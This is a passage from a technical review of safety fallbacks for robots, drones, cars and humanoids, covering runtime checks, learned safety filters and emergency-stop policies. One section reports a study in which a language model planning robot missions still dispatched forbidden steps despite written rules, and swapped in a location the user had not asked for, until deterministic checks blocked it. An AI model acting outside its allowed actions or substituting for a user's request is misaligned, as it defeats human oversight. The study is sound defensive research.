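FORTRESS also departs from the formal design by using learned models to propose landing places and decide which are dangerous, while a simple procedure makes the final choice. Because the learned models do part of the filtering, the two-step proof no longer covers the result. A designer could restore the proof by letting the learned check only remove actions from a certified menu, and by keeping one certified action that it cannot remove. An error in the check could then remove a good option but not add a bad one. FORTRESS instead composes a new path each time, so its recovery is partly generated.

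The recovery actions on the menu can also be learned. In *ReCoVLA* (2026), a vision-language model identifies the type of failure in a robot's tabletop task and activates a matching recovery policy from a library. The policies are trained in simulation rather than formally verified, and the system activates one only for types of failure included in its training.

### A list in the prompt is not a filter

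One way to constrain a language model that chooses the recovery action is to put the menu and the conditions in its instructions and rely on it to respect them. Liu, Sadikoglu and colleagues (2026) tested this with teams of robots in *Physical Agentic AI*. A language model, GPT-5.4 mini, planned missions in which a drone searched for a casualty and a wheeled rover drove to the spot. Eight of the 20 scenarios contained a deliberate fault, such as an unavailable robot or a corrupted position.

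Giving the model a list of the robots' skills raised the share of its planned steps that used real skills with valid arguments from 51% to 96%. The system still sent out 23% of the steps it should have refused, and adding the workflow rules to the instructions did not change that. The figure fell to zero when deterministic software checked each step against the same rules just before the robot acted. The software blocked all eight faulty missions and none of the sound ones. Without it, six of the eight faults made a robot move in the simulator.

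Liu and colleagues repeated the test with software stand-ins for a humanoid and a four-legged robot. The rate was 29% with the skill list, 26% with the rules added and zero with enforcement. To rule out chance differences between plans, they also ran one set of plans both ways. Without enforcement, 9 of 35 steps were wrongly sent out, compared with none with enforcement. The rates would be lower in ordinary use, because the team planted faults in two-fifths of the scenarios. The study covered everyday tasks rather than fallbacks, but its lesson still applies because the two-step argument assumes that the chooser cannot act outside M(x), and written instructions do not ensure this.

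Better information also changed the kind of mistake the model made. When asked to take a red cube to a "rooftop helipad" that did not exist, the model invented a skill if it had no skill list. With the full list and rules, it sent the robot to a real location called "dropoff" instead. A check that the location exists would pass this plan, so the team added a rule against replacing what the user asked for. On a verified menu, such a substitution would be safe but possibly wasteful.

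### Learned choosers against written rules

A written rule has the advantage that engineers can read it. *DAA for an Autonomous Delivery Drone* (Callari, Kamon and colleagues, 2026) compares two such rules for Amazon's delivery drones. The drone may detect a crewed aircraft only when it is a few hundred metres away, which leaves seconds to react. The drone then makes a pre-programmed sidestep of up to 30 metres from its route, and the rule picks only the direction. Much of the earlier work on this problem adapted the advisories that airliners use.

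The first rule steers directly away from the point where the other aircraft should pass closest. The second steers at right angles to the plane that contains both aircraft's directions of travel, because the drone's cameras measure an aircraft's direction well but its distance badly, so the true passing point could lie almost anywhere near that plane. Both rules need only a few lines of vector arithmetic.

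In 10,000 simulated encounters, 980 ended in a collision if the drone did nothing. The first rule reduced this to 81 (8.3%) and the second to 34 (3.5%). The first rule also caused 48 collisions in encounters that would otherwise have been harmless, compared with 9 for the second. But when the team halved the vertical room to 15 metres, the first rule did better, at 8.8% compared with 12.7% for the second. The second rule usually steers up or down, so it lost half of its escape distance. A written rule can fail badly when conditions change, although here the engineers could see why and what to correct. The team did not test a learned chooser.

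Three studies of robot arms compare learned choosers with simpler ones. In *ForkCast*, Wen, Zeng and colleagues (2026) gave a robot three options: carry on, move the camera for a better view, or plan a new grasp. A network predicts the state of the task after each option, and the robot takes the option with the best predicted result. The team disrupted the task by hiding the target object or making it slip.

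In *SafeLoop* (Lou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a network predicts how likely a collision or a dropped object is and how soon it would happen. A chooser then decides whether the arm should carry on, save its current position or retreat to a saved one. The team compared a learned chooser with a rule that applied fixed thresholds to the same predictions.

| Study and measure | Simpler method | Learned chooser | Runs per method |
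|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues: tasks completed | 21.7% (new grasp on a fixed schedule) | 30.0% | 60 |
| Lou and colleagues: tasks completed | 58.3% (fixed thresholds) | 59.6% | 384 |
| Lou and colleagues: runs with a collision, jam or uncontrolled movement | 7.3% (fixed thresholds) | 5.2% | 384 |
| Zhong and colleagues: tasks completed | 55% (shield, no learned ranking) | 62% | 600 |
| Zhong and colleagues: episodes with a collision | 4% (shield, no learned ranking) | 3% | 600 |

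The learned chooser did better in every comparison, but mostly by small margins. In Lou and colleagues' study, the arm had a collision, jam or uncontrolled movement in 20.8% of runs without protection. The threshold rule prevented most of these failures, and the learned chooser had eight fewer than the rule, out of 384 runs. The learned chooser had also begun its training by imitating the rule. In Zhong and colleagues' study, the gain in completed tasks is unlikely to be due to chance, but the difference in collisions could be.

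ForkCast has the largest gain but the fewest runs, 18 successes against 13. Planning a new grasp worked best when the object slipped (10 of 30 runs), and moving the camera worked best when something hid it (7 of 30). A rule that chose between these two actions based on the type of failure, which ForkCast did not test, would have succeeded in about 17 of 60 runs, one fewer than the network. Telling the two failures apart may itself take a learned model, but that is a narrower job than predicting the outcome of every option.

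None of these three menus consists of recovery actions that engineers have proved safe. Lou and colleagues say that a saved position is "not a formal certificate". The studies therefore provide evidence about how well networks choose, but little about a complete verified menu.

Learning has a clearer advantage where failures are frequent and a poor choice does limited harm. Narya, a system Microsoft engineers described in 2020, predicts which machines in the Azure cloud are about to fail and chooses a response to each. It tries different mitigations on live cases and shifts towards those that interrupt customers least. Over 15 months of use, it reduced interruptions by 26% on average compared with the fixed strategy it replaced. A large cloud has a steady supply of failures to learn from, but a lorry fleet may see few camera failures on motorways in a year, and nobody would let a model experiment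 during them.

### How accurate the chooser has to be

A simple calculation shows when choosing is worth the risk. Suppose that the fixed stop costs 1 unit, the right choice from the menu costs 0.2 and a wrong choice costs 3. If the chooser is wrong with probability p, its expected cost is

0.2(1 − p) + 3p = 0.2 + 2.8p

This is less than 1 only if p is below 0.8/2.8, or about 29%. In general, the break-even error rate is (F − R)/(W − R), where F, R and W are the losses from the fixed stop, a right choice and a wrong choice.

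The result depends heavily on W, the harm from a wrong choice. If W is 10, the chooser must be wrong less than about 8% of the time, and if W is 30, less than 3%. The harm can be very large, as when a Cruise driverless car pulled over after a 2023 collision in San Francisco while a pedestrian was trapped beneath it. The break-even rate also falls if the fixed stop is often the best action anyway, because choosing correctly in those cases gains nothing. If the fixed stop is best half the time, the break-even rate falls from 29% to about 17%.

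Measured error rates are close to these thresholds. ForkCast picked the best option in 12 of the 16 test cases where the options led to different results, an error rate of 25%. With so few cases, the true error rate could plausibly be between 10% and 49%. GPT-4 was wrong 10% of the time when deciding whether an air taxi needed a fallback, which would be good enough if the penalty for a mistake were 3, but not if it were 10.

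The chooser could take the fixed stop whenever its estimated chance of error in a given case is above 29%, and use the rest of the menu only when the estimate is lower. This requires *calibration*, meaning that the chooser is wrong about 20% of the time when its estimated chance of error is 20%. Zhong and colleagues found that a network can rank risks well without being calibrated. Adding a calibration term to the training cut the average gap between predicted and actual collision rates from 14 percentage points to 4, while the quality of the ranking barely changed. With a gap of 14 points, an estimated 20% could really be 34%, and the lorry would be better off braking in its lane. Zhong and colleagues also warn that calibration may not hold in a new building or under different lighting, and a fallback often starts because conditions have changed.

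## The case for a generated recovery that is checked before it runs

A verified menu can only offer actions that engineers thought of beforehand. If a broken-down car stands between the lorry and an emergency bay, the menu can offer nothing better than a stop in the lane, but a planner or a neural network could generate a path round the car. Supporters argue that nobody needs to trust the planner or network, as long as a correct test checks the path first and the lorry always has an earlier path that passed to fall back on.

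The approach also suits machines for which a certified recovery is hard to build. Mehmood and colleagues point out that classical Simplex offers no direct way to create a trusted baseline controller and decision module when the dynamics or limits are nonlinear, as they are for an aircraft.

### Black-Box Simplex step by step

Mehmood and colleagues call their design Black-Box Simplex because it uses no information about how either controller works inside. Both controllers can be neural networks, and both can be wrong. The system repeats five steps:

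1. The advanced controller proposes a single command.
2. The baseline controller extends it into a sequence. The proposed command comes first, followed by commands meant to bring the machine somewhere it can easily stay safe.
3. The decision module tests whether the sequence is *permanently safe*. This means that the machine stays within its limits at every step, whatever disturbances the model allows for, and would continue to do so if it repeated the last command forever.
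4. If the sequence passes, the decision module stores it in place of the old one. If it fails, or the test takes too long, the old sequence stays.
5. The machine carries out the first command in the stored sequence, and the decision module deletes that command from the store. The last remaining command is never deleted, so the machine can repeat it.

Suppose the lorry is travelling at 25 m/s, 71 metres behind a stationary queue, and repeats these steps ten times a second. The advanced controller proposes holding this speed for another tenth of a second, which covers 2.5 metres. The baseline controller adds a full stop, which covers 67.5 metres including the brake delay. The total is 70 metres, so the sequence passes. A tenth of a second later the gap is 68.5 metres, and the same proposal fails because it still needs 70 metres. The lorry carries out the stored stop and halts one metre from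 the queue.

In this design, a rejected proposal triggers the fallback. Meanwhile, the planner can keep generating paths into the emergency bay, and the lorry will switch to the first one that passes the check. The advanced controller regains control as soon as one of its proposals passes again.

### What the two theorems prove

The safety theorem has two conditions. The machine must start with a permanently safe sequence in store, and the decision module must never accept a sequence that is not permanently safe. The machine then stays within its limits whatever the two controllers produce. The proof is by induction:

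- At the start, the stored sequence is permanently safe by assumption.
- If the stored sequence is permanently safe at one step, the decision module either keeps it or replaces it with another that is permanently safe.
- After the machine carries out the first command, the rest of the sequence is still permanently safe, because the test covered every later step and every disturbance in the model. The store is therefore safe at the next step too, and at every step after that.

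A decision module that rejected everything would satisfy this theorem, but the lorry would never move. Mehmood and colleagues therefore prove a second result, the transparency theorem. If every command from the advanced controller leaves a safe recovery available, the baseline controller finds a safe recovery whenever one exists, and the decision module accepts every permanently safe sequence, then the advanced controller's command runs at every step. No real system fully meets these conditions, but the theorem helps engineers trace an unwanted intervention to the failure of one of them.

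The safety proof depends on three assumptions, one of which is that a safe starting sequence is available. This is easy to satisfy for a parked lorry, which can stay where it is, but harder for an aircraft already in flight.

The second assumption is that the check is correct. Mehmood, Bak and colleagues acknowledge in a shorter paper, *Safe CPS from Unsafe Controllers*, that their decision module is more complex than the classical one. The lorry's braking rule is one line of arithmetic, whereas a check on the path into the bay has to simulate steering, tyre grip and other traffic. By Littlewood and Rushby's reasoning, each addition makes it harder to claim that the trusted part is probably perfect.

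The third assumption is that there is an accurate model of the machine and its surroundings, including the sensor readings. Mehmood and colleagues consider this reasonable because conventional control theory also needs an accurate model. However, a generated path usually relies on more of the model than a lane stop does.

### What the simulations found

Mehmood and colleagues first tested the system on simulated robots that started around a circle and had to swap sides. The researchers weakened both controllers by cutting short the calculations that produce their commands. With twelve robots, the decision module rejected ten proposals and used stored sequences instead. All the robots reached their targets, and no two came closer than 1.724 units, where the minimum allowed distance was 1.7.

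The second test used a detailed simulation of F-16 aircraft flying towards each other across a circle. The advanced controller flew each aircraft straight across. The baseline controller used neural networks that compress a collision-avoidance system for pairs of aircraft, which was not designed for larger groups. The team compared these networks on their own with the same networks inside Black-Box Simplex.

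| Aircraft | Closest approach, networks alone | Closest approach, with the check | Limit used in the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 175 ft | 1,602 ft | 1,500 ft |
| 4 | 5,342 ft | 1,600 ft | 1,500 ft |
| 15 | Collision | 1,500.5 ft | 1,500 ft |

With four aircraft, both systems were safe, but the networks alone pushed the aircraft much further off course than necessary. With fifteen, the checked aircraft fell into a pattern like traffic on a roundabout, which nobody had programmed and a menu would be unlikely to contain. The limit was also easy to change. In a test with seven aircraft, the team set it to 1,500, 1,000 and 500 feet in turn, and the aircraft avoided collisions each time. Changing the limit in the original system would have meant retraining its networks.

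The half-foot margin with fifteen aircraft shows how closely the system can approach its limit. It overrides the advanced controller only when it has to, so engineers must build an allowance for error into the limit. These simulations did not test whether such an allowance would be large enough, because the check used the same flight model as the simulated aircraft, and a real F-16 would not match that model exactly.

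### How long the checks take

For the robots, the check was fast even when it accounted for uncertainty. The team computed *reachable sets*, which contain every state the robots could be in at each future moment. On an ordinary laptop, this took about 1.5 milliseconds for seven robots with sensor errors and 2 milliseconds with random disturbances. The robots needed a new command only every 300 milliseconds.

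Checking a plan takes more computation for the aircraft. The laptop simulated one F-16 about 55 times faster than real time, and the system made a new decision every two seconds. In that time it could simulate about 110 seconds of flight, which is 37 seconds each for three aircraft but about 7 each for fifteen. A plan has to continue until the aircraft are moving away from each other, and a quarter turn alone takes 30 seconds at 3 degrees per second, the strongest turn the networks command. Checking such plans in time for fifteen aircraft would therefore need a faster computer, or several working in parallel.

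Uncertainty makes the problem even harder. The aircraft check simulated a single future with no disturbances. Fifteen F-16s have 240 state variables in total, and Mehmood and colleagues doubt that any existing tool for computing reachable sets of nonlinear systems could handle that many. Late checks would not make the aircraft unsafe, but if every check ran late, the aircraft would follow their first stored sequence, flying in clockwise circles forever and never getting across.

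### Model predictive shielding

*Model predictive shielding*, a closely related method, splits the backup into two parts (Bastani, 2019, *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding*). A recovery policy, which can be a neural network, steers the machine toward a safe resting state. A simple balancing rule, which engineers verify in advance, then keeps it there. Before each command from the main network runs, the software simulates that command followed by the recovery policy. It allows the command only if the simulated machine reaches the region where the balancing rule is verified to work, within a set number of steps and without breaking a limit.

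This check covers only the machine's current state, so it avoids verifying a network for every possible state. Bastani tested it on a simulated cart that had to move right while balancing a pole to within about 9 degrees of upright. Both policies were small neural networks trained on runs of 200 steps. In runs of that length, the main network kept the pole within the limit even without the shield. When Bastani extended the runs to 1,000 steps, the main network almost never kept the pole within the limit without the shield, but always did with it.

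Bastani also tried the shield without the learned recovery policy. The pole stayed up, but the cart hardly moved, because it could not leave the small region where the balancing rule was verified. The learned recovery therefore let the cart move more freely, while the check and the balancing rule kept it safe. The proof did not strictly cover this cart, because it requires equations of a simpler form than the cart's real ones, which Bastani approximated. The method also assumes accurate perception and a machine that behaves exactly as predicted, although *Robust Model Predictive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Dynamics* (2019) extends it to machines with random disturbances.

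### Fail-safe motion planning on real roads

In the F-16 simulation, every aircraft follows its part of the shared plan. Other drivers give no such undertaking. Pek and Althoff, in *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization*, deal with this by checking a car's plan against everything that other road users could legally do. Their system works as follows:

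1. Any planner, including a learned one, proposes an intended motion based on what other road users will most likely do.
2. The software computes every place that each of them could legally reach at each future moment.
3. It finds the last point on the intended motion from which the car could still escape a collision.
4. From that point it plans a *fail-safe trajectory*, which brakes if braking is enough and otherwise swerves. This trajectory must end in a state that the car can keep safe indefinitely, such as a standstill.
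5. If this succeeds, the car follows the intended motion and repeats the process. If not, it continues on its previous verified plan, including the fail-safe part.

The induction starts with the car parked. One way to end a plan safely is to leave a large enough gap behind the vehicle in front. If the other vehicle can brake at least as hard, the gap has to be

v²/2a − v_b²/2a_b + vδ

where v and a are the car's own speed and braking rate, v_b and a_b are those of the vehicle in front, and δ is the braking delay. Take the lorry behind a car, both travelling at 25 m/s. The lorry needs 67.5 metres to stop, as before. The car brakes at 8 m/s² and needs 39.1, so the gap must be at least 28.4 metres.

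Pek and Althoff ran 127 driving experiments with a BMW 7-series, and the car remained safe in all of them. In one, they gave it a deliberately bad planner, which chose random speeds, weaved from side to side and ignored a foam car in the lane. The fail-safe trajectory stopped the BMW before it reached the foam car. In other experiments, the BMW swerved around a foam pedestrian and a simulated vehicle that cut in.

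They also measured how often the check would interfere in ordinary traffic by running it on recordings of four human drives along a 17-kilometre route near Munich. On the drive with the most interventions, 101 of 6,157 verification attempts failed, or 1.6%. The interventions were justified in 47 of these cases, mostly because the driver was too close to the vehicle in front or the surroundings were too uncertain. The other 54 were false alarms, 33 because the software did not account for the right-of-way rules, 14 because the planner failed to find a trajectory that existed, and 7 because a vehicle had left the mapped area. The longest unnecessary intervention lasted 1.75 seconds and would have slowed the car by about 30%.

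Predicting the traffic and planning the escape took about 36 milliseconds on average, during which the lorry would travel less than a metre. Checking a path is therefore practical for one road vehicle on 2020 hardware. But the guarantee is only that the car will not cause a collision while others obey the law. *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents* (Pek, Manzinger and colleagues, 2020) calls this "legal safety". When the car stays in its lane, the planner ignores vehicles behind it, because the law requires them to keep their distance. If the coach behind the lorry is too close, a verified stop could still end in a collision. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a review of the field, also warns that a fail-safe manoeuvre might provoke a collision when others break the rules.

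Pek and Althoff let a learned planner propose the intended motion but not the fail-safe trajectory, because the fail-safe planner has to meet strict deadlines and be open to audit. This is stricter than Black-Box Simplex, perhaps partly because Pek and Althoff's fail-safe planner enforces the safety conditions itself while it searches for a path, so engineers have to trust it. If a separate check tests the finished path, the planner can be late or wrong without making the machine unsafe.

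In *SanDRA* (2025), a language model proposes driving actions for a car, and the software checks them one by one until reachability analysis verifies one as safe. In parallel, the software computes a fail-safe plan that always leads to a state in which the car can remain safe. The language model influences how the car drives in normal traffic but does not choose the fail-safe plan.

### When the check is itself learned

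If a neural network replaces the calculation used so far to check proposals, wrongly accepting a plan is worse than wrongly rejecting one. After a wrong rejection, the machine follows its stored plan and only loses time. A wrong acceptance replaces a good stored plan with a bad one, so the induction proof no longer holds. The machine will then follow the bad plan the next time the check rejects a proposal, even if that rejection is correct.

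As with a certified menu, engineers can avoid this problem by using the learned check only to reject paths that have already passed the calculated check. The safety theorem still holds because it allows the decision module to reject any number of proposals.

A veto is not enough when no check can be calculated fast enough. A standard exact method, *Hamilton–Jacobi reachability*, computes, for each state, the smallest safety margin the machine would have from then on if controlled as well as possible. If the margin is positive, the machine can avoid failure. The method divides each state variable into a grid, so the work grows exponentially with the number of variables. With 100 grid points per variable, four variables require 100 million points, and ten require 10²⁰. Researchers therefore train a network to estimate the margin and a recovery policy that tries to maximise it. Together, these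 are called a *learned safety filter*.

Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2025), in *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters*, try to restore a guarantee with *conformal prediction*, a statistical method for putting error bounds on any model's output. They ran the learned recovery from 10,000 sample states, recorded how much the network overestimated the margin in each, and chose a correction large enough to cover 94% of these errors. The recovery takes over whenever the estimate minus the correction is zero or less. If new states resemble the sample, then at least 94% of the time the corrected estimate will be no higher than the margin the recovery actually achieves.

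The test simulated a car overtaking on a two-way road, with 50 runs for each method. Without a filter, the car crashed or left the road in 46% of runs. With each of five separately trained filters, it did so in 2% to 22% of runs, and with all five combined, in 4%.

The worst filter had the largest correction, so its recovery took over earliest. Switching early is the cautious choice in classical Simplex, but Tabbara and colleagues think it made things worse here, because the learned recovery had trained mainly on states close to danger and behaved unpredictably far from it. The experiment does not prove this, since a large correction also indicates a less accurate network. But it suggests that adding a safety margin to a learned recovery does not always make it safer.

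The 94% figure also has a weakness. The correction changes when the recovery takes over, so the car enters different states from those in the sample. Tabbara and colleagues therefore add a second stage, running the finished system from random starting points and counting the failures. With k failures in N runs, the probability of a safe run follows a Beta(N − k, k + 1) distribution. The combined filter failed in 2 of 50 runs, which gives 95% confidence that its failure rate is below about 12%. They would need about 30,000 runs without a failure to show with the same confidence that the rate is below 1 in 10,000. Either result would apply only to traffic like that in the tests.

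Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026), in *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, adjust the correction while the system runs, increasing it when the network has recently overestimated safety and reducing it when it has not. Over a long enough period, the network overestimates safety by more than the correction on a share of steps close to a level the designer chooses. This holds even if conditions change, but Huriot and colleagues call it a "soft" guarantee, and they do not certify that the learned recovery is safe.

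The guarantee is also weak over a short emergency. With their settings and a target error rate of 20%, the average error rate after T steps can differ from the target by up to 17/T. After 1,000 steps, that is 1.7 percentage points. Over a ten-second fallback with ten checks a second, it is 17 points, so the error rate could reach 37%. A system that had run for hours would meet its long-run target even if the network were wrong throughout those ten seconds.

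In a simulated driving task, the adaptive filter reduced unsafe steps per 1,000 from 140 with a fixed-threshold filter to between 20 and 54, depending on the target. These figures are not collision counts, because the learned network itself determined which steps counted as unsafe. The car also reached only about one goal per run with either filter, compared with about six without one.

Other teams have the software learn a model of how the machine moves and use it to calculate the consequences. *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (2026) uses such a model to verify, at a chosen confidence level, that a machine is likely to stay safe over a fixed number of steps. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) accepts states from which a backup policy will recover with high probability. Both replace the certainty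 of the Black-Box Simplex theorem with a probability. *Verifiable Safety Q-Filters via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Multiplicative Q-Networks* (2025) aims to keep the certainty by setting conditions that, if verified for a trained network, prove its safety properties. A learned check that met these conditions could support the original theorem, but engineers would have to verify a network in advance, which checking at run time was meant to avoid.

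### What still has to be fixed in advance

A system with a runtime check still needs a fixed fallback. Engineers must supply the first stored plan and decide which final states count as permanently safe.

| System | Starting plan or state | Where an accepted plan must end |
|---|---|---|
| Mehmood and colleagues: robots | Stay at rest | Moving in straight lines that never cross |
| Mehmood and colleagues: F-16s | Circle forever | Nearly level flight, with all aircraft moving apart |
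| Bastani: cart and pole | Inside the verified balancing region | Inside the same region |
| Pek and Althoff: car | Stay parked | A standstill, or a gap that still allows braking or swerving |

The planner or network chooses only what happens between the failure and the final state. For the lorry, it could choose the route around the broken-down car, but that route must still end with the lorry stationary in a place that engineers have defined as safe. Engineers therefore fix the state in which every plan must finish, instead of the lorry's first action after a failure.

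The stored plan may itself be generated. If the planner fails while the lorry is halfway around the broken-down car, the lorry will finish the manoeuvre by following the stored commands. These commands do not correct for errors along the way, so small errors add up. If the lorry's speed is wrong by 0.5 m/s, its position will be wrong by 5 metres after ten seconds. The check has to allow for this over the whole plan, so a long manoeuvre into a bay needs more free space around it than a short stop.

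The method also needs a safe final state. If engineers cannot identify one, no sequence can pass the test, and the machine has no stored plan to follow when a proposal fails.

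## The case for learned recovery where no safe stop exists

Fixed actions, verified menus and runtime checks all need a controller that engineers know will bring the machine to safety. Some machines can reach states from which no such controller works. Supporters of learned recovery argue that the only alternative in those states is no recovery at all, so the lack of a proof is no reason to refuse a learned one.

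Robertson and Manghwani (2022), in *Assured Autonomy Using Dynamic Monitors and Simulation (ADAM DMS)*, describe a gust of wind flipping a quadcopter as it flies past a building. The autopilot cannot recover from some orientations, even at a great height. A skilled pilot flying manually can often save the quadcopter, so recovery is possible. The researchers used reinforcement learning to find a way to do it. They started a simulated quadcopter just outside the region the autopilot could handle, trained it to get back, and then moved the starting point. After weeks of training, it could recover from any orientation if it had enough height.

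The program also found a recovery that few engineers would include in a list of recovery actions. From nearly upside down, the quadcopter can reverse its rotors, fly inverted, climb, and only then turn upright, which can save it when it is too low to turn over at once. All of these results come from simulation. The project ended before the team could transfer a policy from a fast, crude, windless simulator to a more detailed one.

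The case for learned recovery requires both that the machine has no *passive safe state*, in which it would stay safe without power or control, and that no verified recovery works from its current state. The first condition is not enough by itself. Neither an aircraft in flight nor an inverted pendulum has a passive safe state, yet Auto GCAS can save an F-16 and a verified rule can keep the pendulum balanced.

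### Emergency stops for robots that balance

This question is most pressing for humanoid robots. A *category 0* emergency stop cuts the power at once, which is usually safe for a robot arm bolted to the floor. In Machine Design's *Beyond the Collision*, Nathan Bivans of the vendor FORT Robotics argues that the same stop could be more dangerous than the original hazard on a walking humanoid, because the robot can no longer catch itself.

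Agility Robotics encountered a similar problem with its warehouse humanoid, Digit. According to the company's *Built for the Real World*, an early version relied on an external safety controller and fell over if communication failed. The company later put a safety controller on board and added a *category 1* stop. According to Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations*, this stop keeps the motors powered while the robot slows down, then cuts the power.

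Locking the joints doesn't solve the problem either. A report on humanoid standards by the engineering association IEEE (2025) warns that designers must assume a locked pose is unstable. The actions that keep the robot balanced therefore become part of its safety system, and the report found no standard tests for them. It offers an example of how to classify a robot's response to an emergency stop, fault or power loss:

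| Level | Response |
|---|---|
| 0 | Cut all power immediately |
| 1 | Apply brakes |
| 2 | Curl up, whatever the surroundings |
| 3 | Observe the surroundings, then plan and move to a safe state |
| 4 | Always move so that a failure would not endanger anyone nearby |

A learned recovery would fit best at level 3. Level 4, the highest, instead constrains normal operation to reduce the need for a clever recovery, for example by keeping the robot in poses from which it would fall away from people.

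ISO is developing a safety standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial mobile robots that need active control to stay balanced. Existing standards do not cover these robots' hazards, according to a proposal for the new one listed by BSI, the British standards body. Novanta's *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* gives July 2025 as the start of work, and by June 2026 a committee was reviewing a draft. ISO recognises in its public summary that such a robot could become unstable without power. The summary contains no specific requirements for emergency stops, so it leaves open whether a learned controller may carry one out.

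Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026) studied a stop of this kind in *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, using a Unitree G1 humanoid that picks up an object from a conveyor cart, carries it and puts it down. The recovery action, fixed in advance, is to stand upright with both feet on the ground and the arms in a set position. A trained policy carries it out without taking the surroundings into account. The team sampled states evenly through the task in simulation, and stopping from 28.7% of them would have ended in a collision or a fall. Typically, the upper body hit something while the legs stayed still.

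The team then trained a network to predict whether the stop would work from the current state, so that the robot could stop before it was too late. On five new runs with the real robot, the network flagged 94.1% of the unsafe states but also 30% of the safe ones. It was less reliable when conditions changed. In simulation, it flagged 88.8% of unsafe states under normal conditions but only 74.7% when the floor had more grip, because the robot's feet caught and it tipped over in ways that were not in the training data.

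### From one recovery policy to several

*Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020) paired a task policy with a learned recovery policy so that robots would break fewer safety limits during reinforcement learning. The system first used recorded data to learn where violations were likely. The task policy then pursued only the task, and the recovery policy took over to guide the robot to safety when a violation seemed likely. Compared with five methods that made a single policy balance the task and safety, the system's trade-off between successes and violations was 2 to 20 times better in simulation and three times better on a physical robot.

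*Agile But Safe* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) applies a similar division to fast legged robots. Its agile policy had learned to avoid some collisions, but not reliably. The researchers recorded the policy's runs and trained a network to estimate a *reach-avoid value*, which indicates whether the policy will reach its goal without a collision. If the network predicts failure, the recovery policy takes over. Estimating this value is easier than calculating what the best possible controller could do, but the value predicts only the agile policy's failures, not the recovery policy's.

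Ju, Liu and colleagues (2026) report in *Continue, Abort, or Fall* that some teams have since trained humanoids to fall in ways that limit damage, and others have combined the task and the recovery in a single network. In another 2026 study, by Long, Abbeel and colleagues, a humanoid that receives a stop command chooses between staying upright and a damped fall. Ju and colleagues extend this choice to acrobatics, where a robot in mid-air cannot stand still.

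### Continue, abort or fall

A flip lasts one or two seconds. If it goes wrong, the robot may still be able to land on its feet, so an immediate switch to a protective fall would sometimes give up too much. Ju and colleagues' system, Viability-Aware Policy Selection (VAPS), has three learned policies:

- **Continue** follows a flip recorded from a human. During training, each attempt ended as soon as the robot strayed too far from the recording, so this policy never learned to recover.
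- **Abort** gives up the flip and tries to land upright on both feet.
- **Protective fall** accepts that the robot will fall and limits the forces on its head, hands and joints.

The team trained the two backup policies from simulated states in which disturbances had pushed the first policy off course. For each of the first two policies, a network estimates its *viability*, the probability that the robot will not fall soon if that policy stays in control:

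V(s) = P(no fall within the next H steps, starting from state s)

A fall means that any part of the robot other than its feet touches the ground. H is 50 steps, or one second, and the network uses the last 0.4 seconds of observations. The robot applies the following rule 50 times a second:

1. If the viability of continuing is above 0.2, continue.
2. Otherwise, if the viability of aborting is above 0.87, abort.
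3. Otherwise, carry out the protective fall.

During a flip, the robot may only move down this list. It can switch from an abort to a protective fall if the abort starts to fail, but it cannot resume the flip. The list resembles a verified menu, except that no action on it has a certified region, so safety depends on both the networks and the policies.

The team tested a simulated Unitree G1 doing front flips under random disturbances. The table gives the percentage of all attempts with each outcome.

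| Method | Flip completed | Robot fell | Head hit | Hand hit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue only | 62.1 | 37.9 | 27.7 | 36.6 |
| Abort as the only backup | 59.6 | 7.4 | 5.0 | 7.4 |
| Protective fall as the only backup | 59.6 | 40.4 | 2.0 | 11.8 |
| VAPS, choosing a backup once | 59.6 | 26.2 | 2.2 | 9.3 |
| VAPS, full rule | 59.6 | 26.1 | 1.6 | 8.8 |
| One network trained for both the flip and safety | 61.9 | 37.9 | 24.0 | 36.1 |
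| One network imitating ideal choices (version with fewest head impacts) | 56.3 | 42.3 | 10.1 | 39.7 |

VAPS almost eliminated head impacts but lowered the flip completion rate by 2.5 percentage points. The single networks did much worse. Ju and colleagues conclude that these networks learned how to fall but not when to give up the flip. On a second simulated robot, the LimX Oli, VAPS reduced head impacts from 15.5% to 1.1% and falls from 19.3% to 9.1%.

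However, the G1 fell much less often when it always aborted than when VAPS chose between the two backups. The threshold of 0.87 is strict, so VAPS chose a protective fall in many cases where an abort would have kept the robot upright. Falls with VAPS were gentler on the head, with an average peak force of 29 newtons per fall, compared with 1,076 when the robot always aborted. But averaged over all attempts, including those without a fall, the peak force on parts other than the feet was about 530 newtons with VAPS and 156 with the abort alone.

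VAPS is therefore the better choice if the main concern is protecting the robot's expensive, camera-filled head. If the robot might fall on someone, always aborting could be safer. The experiment measured damage to the robot, not danger to people. It also shows that a system can benefit from a learned recovery without a learned chooser.

The hardware results are encouraging but few. The network correctly identified the outcomes of all 13 side flips by a real LimX Oli, eight successes and five failures, and gave an average warning of 0.54 seconds. With only five failures, the true rate of missed failures could be as high as 45%. The team then tested the full system 18 times, raising the first threshold to 0.3 so that the backups would run more often. The last policy to take control achieved its aim in 15 of these trials, which is consistent with a true success rate from 59% to 96%.

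### Whether a safe stop could exist after all

None of these systems has a guarantee for disturbances outside its tests. Performance fell as the simulated disturbances grew. At the strongest of three levels, the abort policy returned the robot to standing in only 62% of runs, although the protective fall still kept its head off the ground in 96%. A real failure might have a different cause, such as a broken motor.

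The thresholds have no theoretical basis either. Ju and colleagues chose theirs so that the system would interrupt at most 1% of stable test runs. Under the random disturbances, VAPS lost about 4% of the flips that the robot would otherwise have completed. A different threshold would change the balance between lost flips and damage.

A more basic objection is that designers may accept too readily that no safe stop exists. A humanoid in the middle of a flip has no safe stop only because someone chose to have it flip. A team could practise flips with the robot on an overhead tether, and a warehouse could use a robot with a wide wheeled base that stays upright without power. IEEE suggests that when someone approaches, a humanoid could stand almost motionless with both feet on the ground, posed to fall away from them. A parachute like the one on Lazarus and colleagues' simulated drone might save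 a flipped quadcopter, but it would add weight and need enough height to work.

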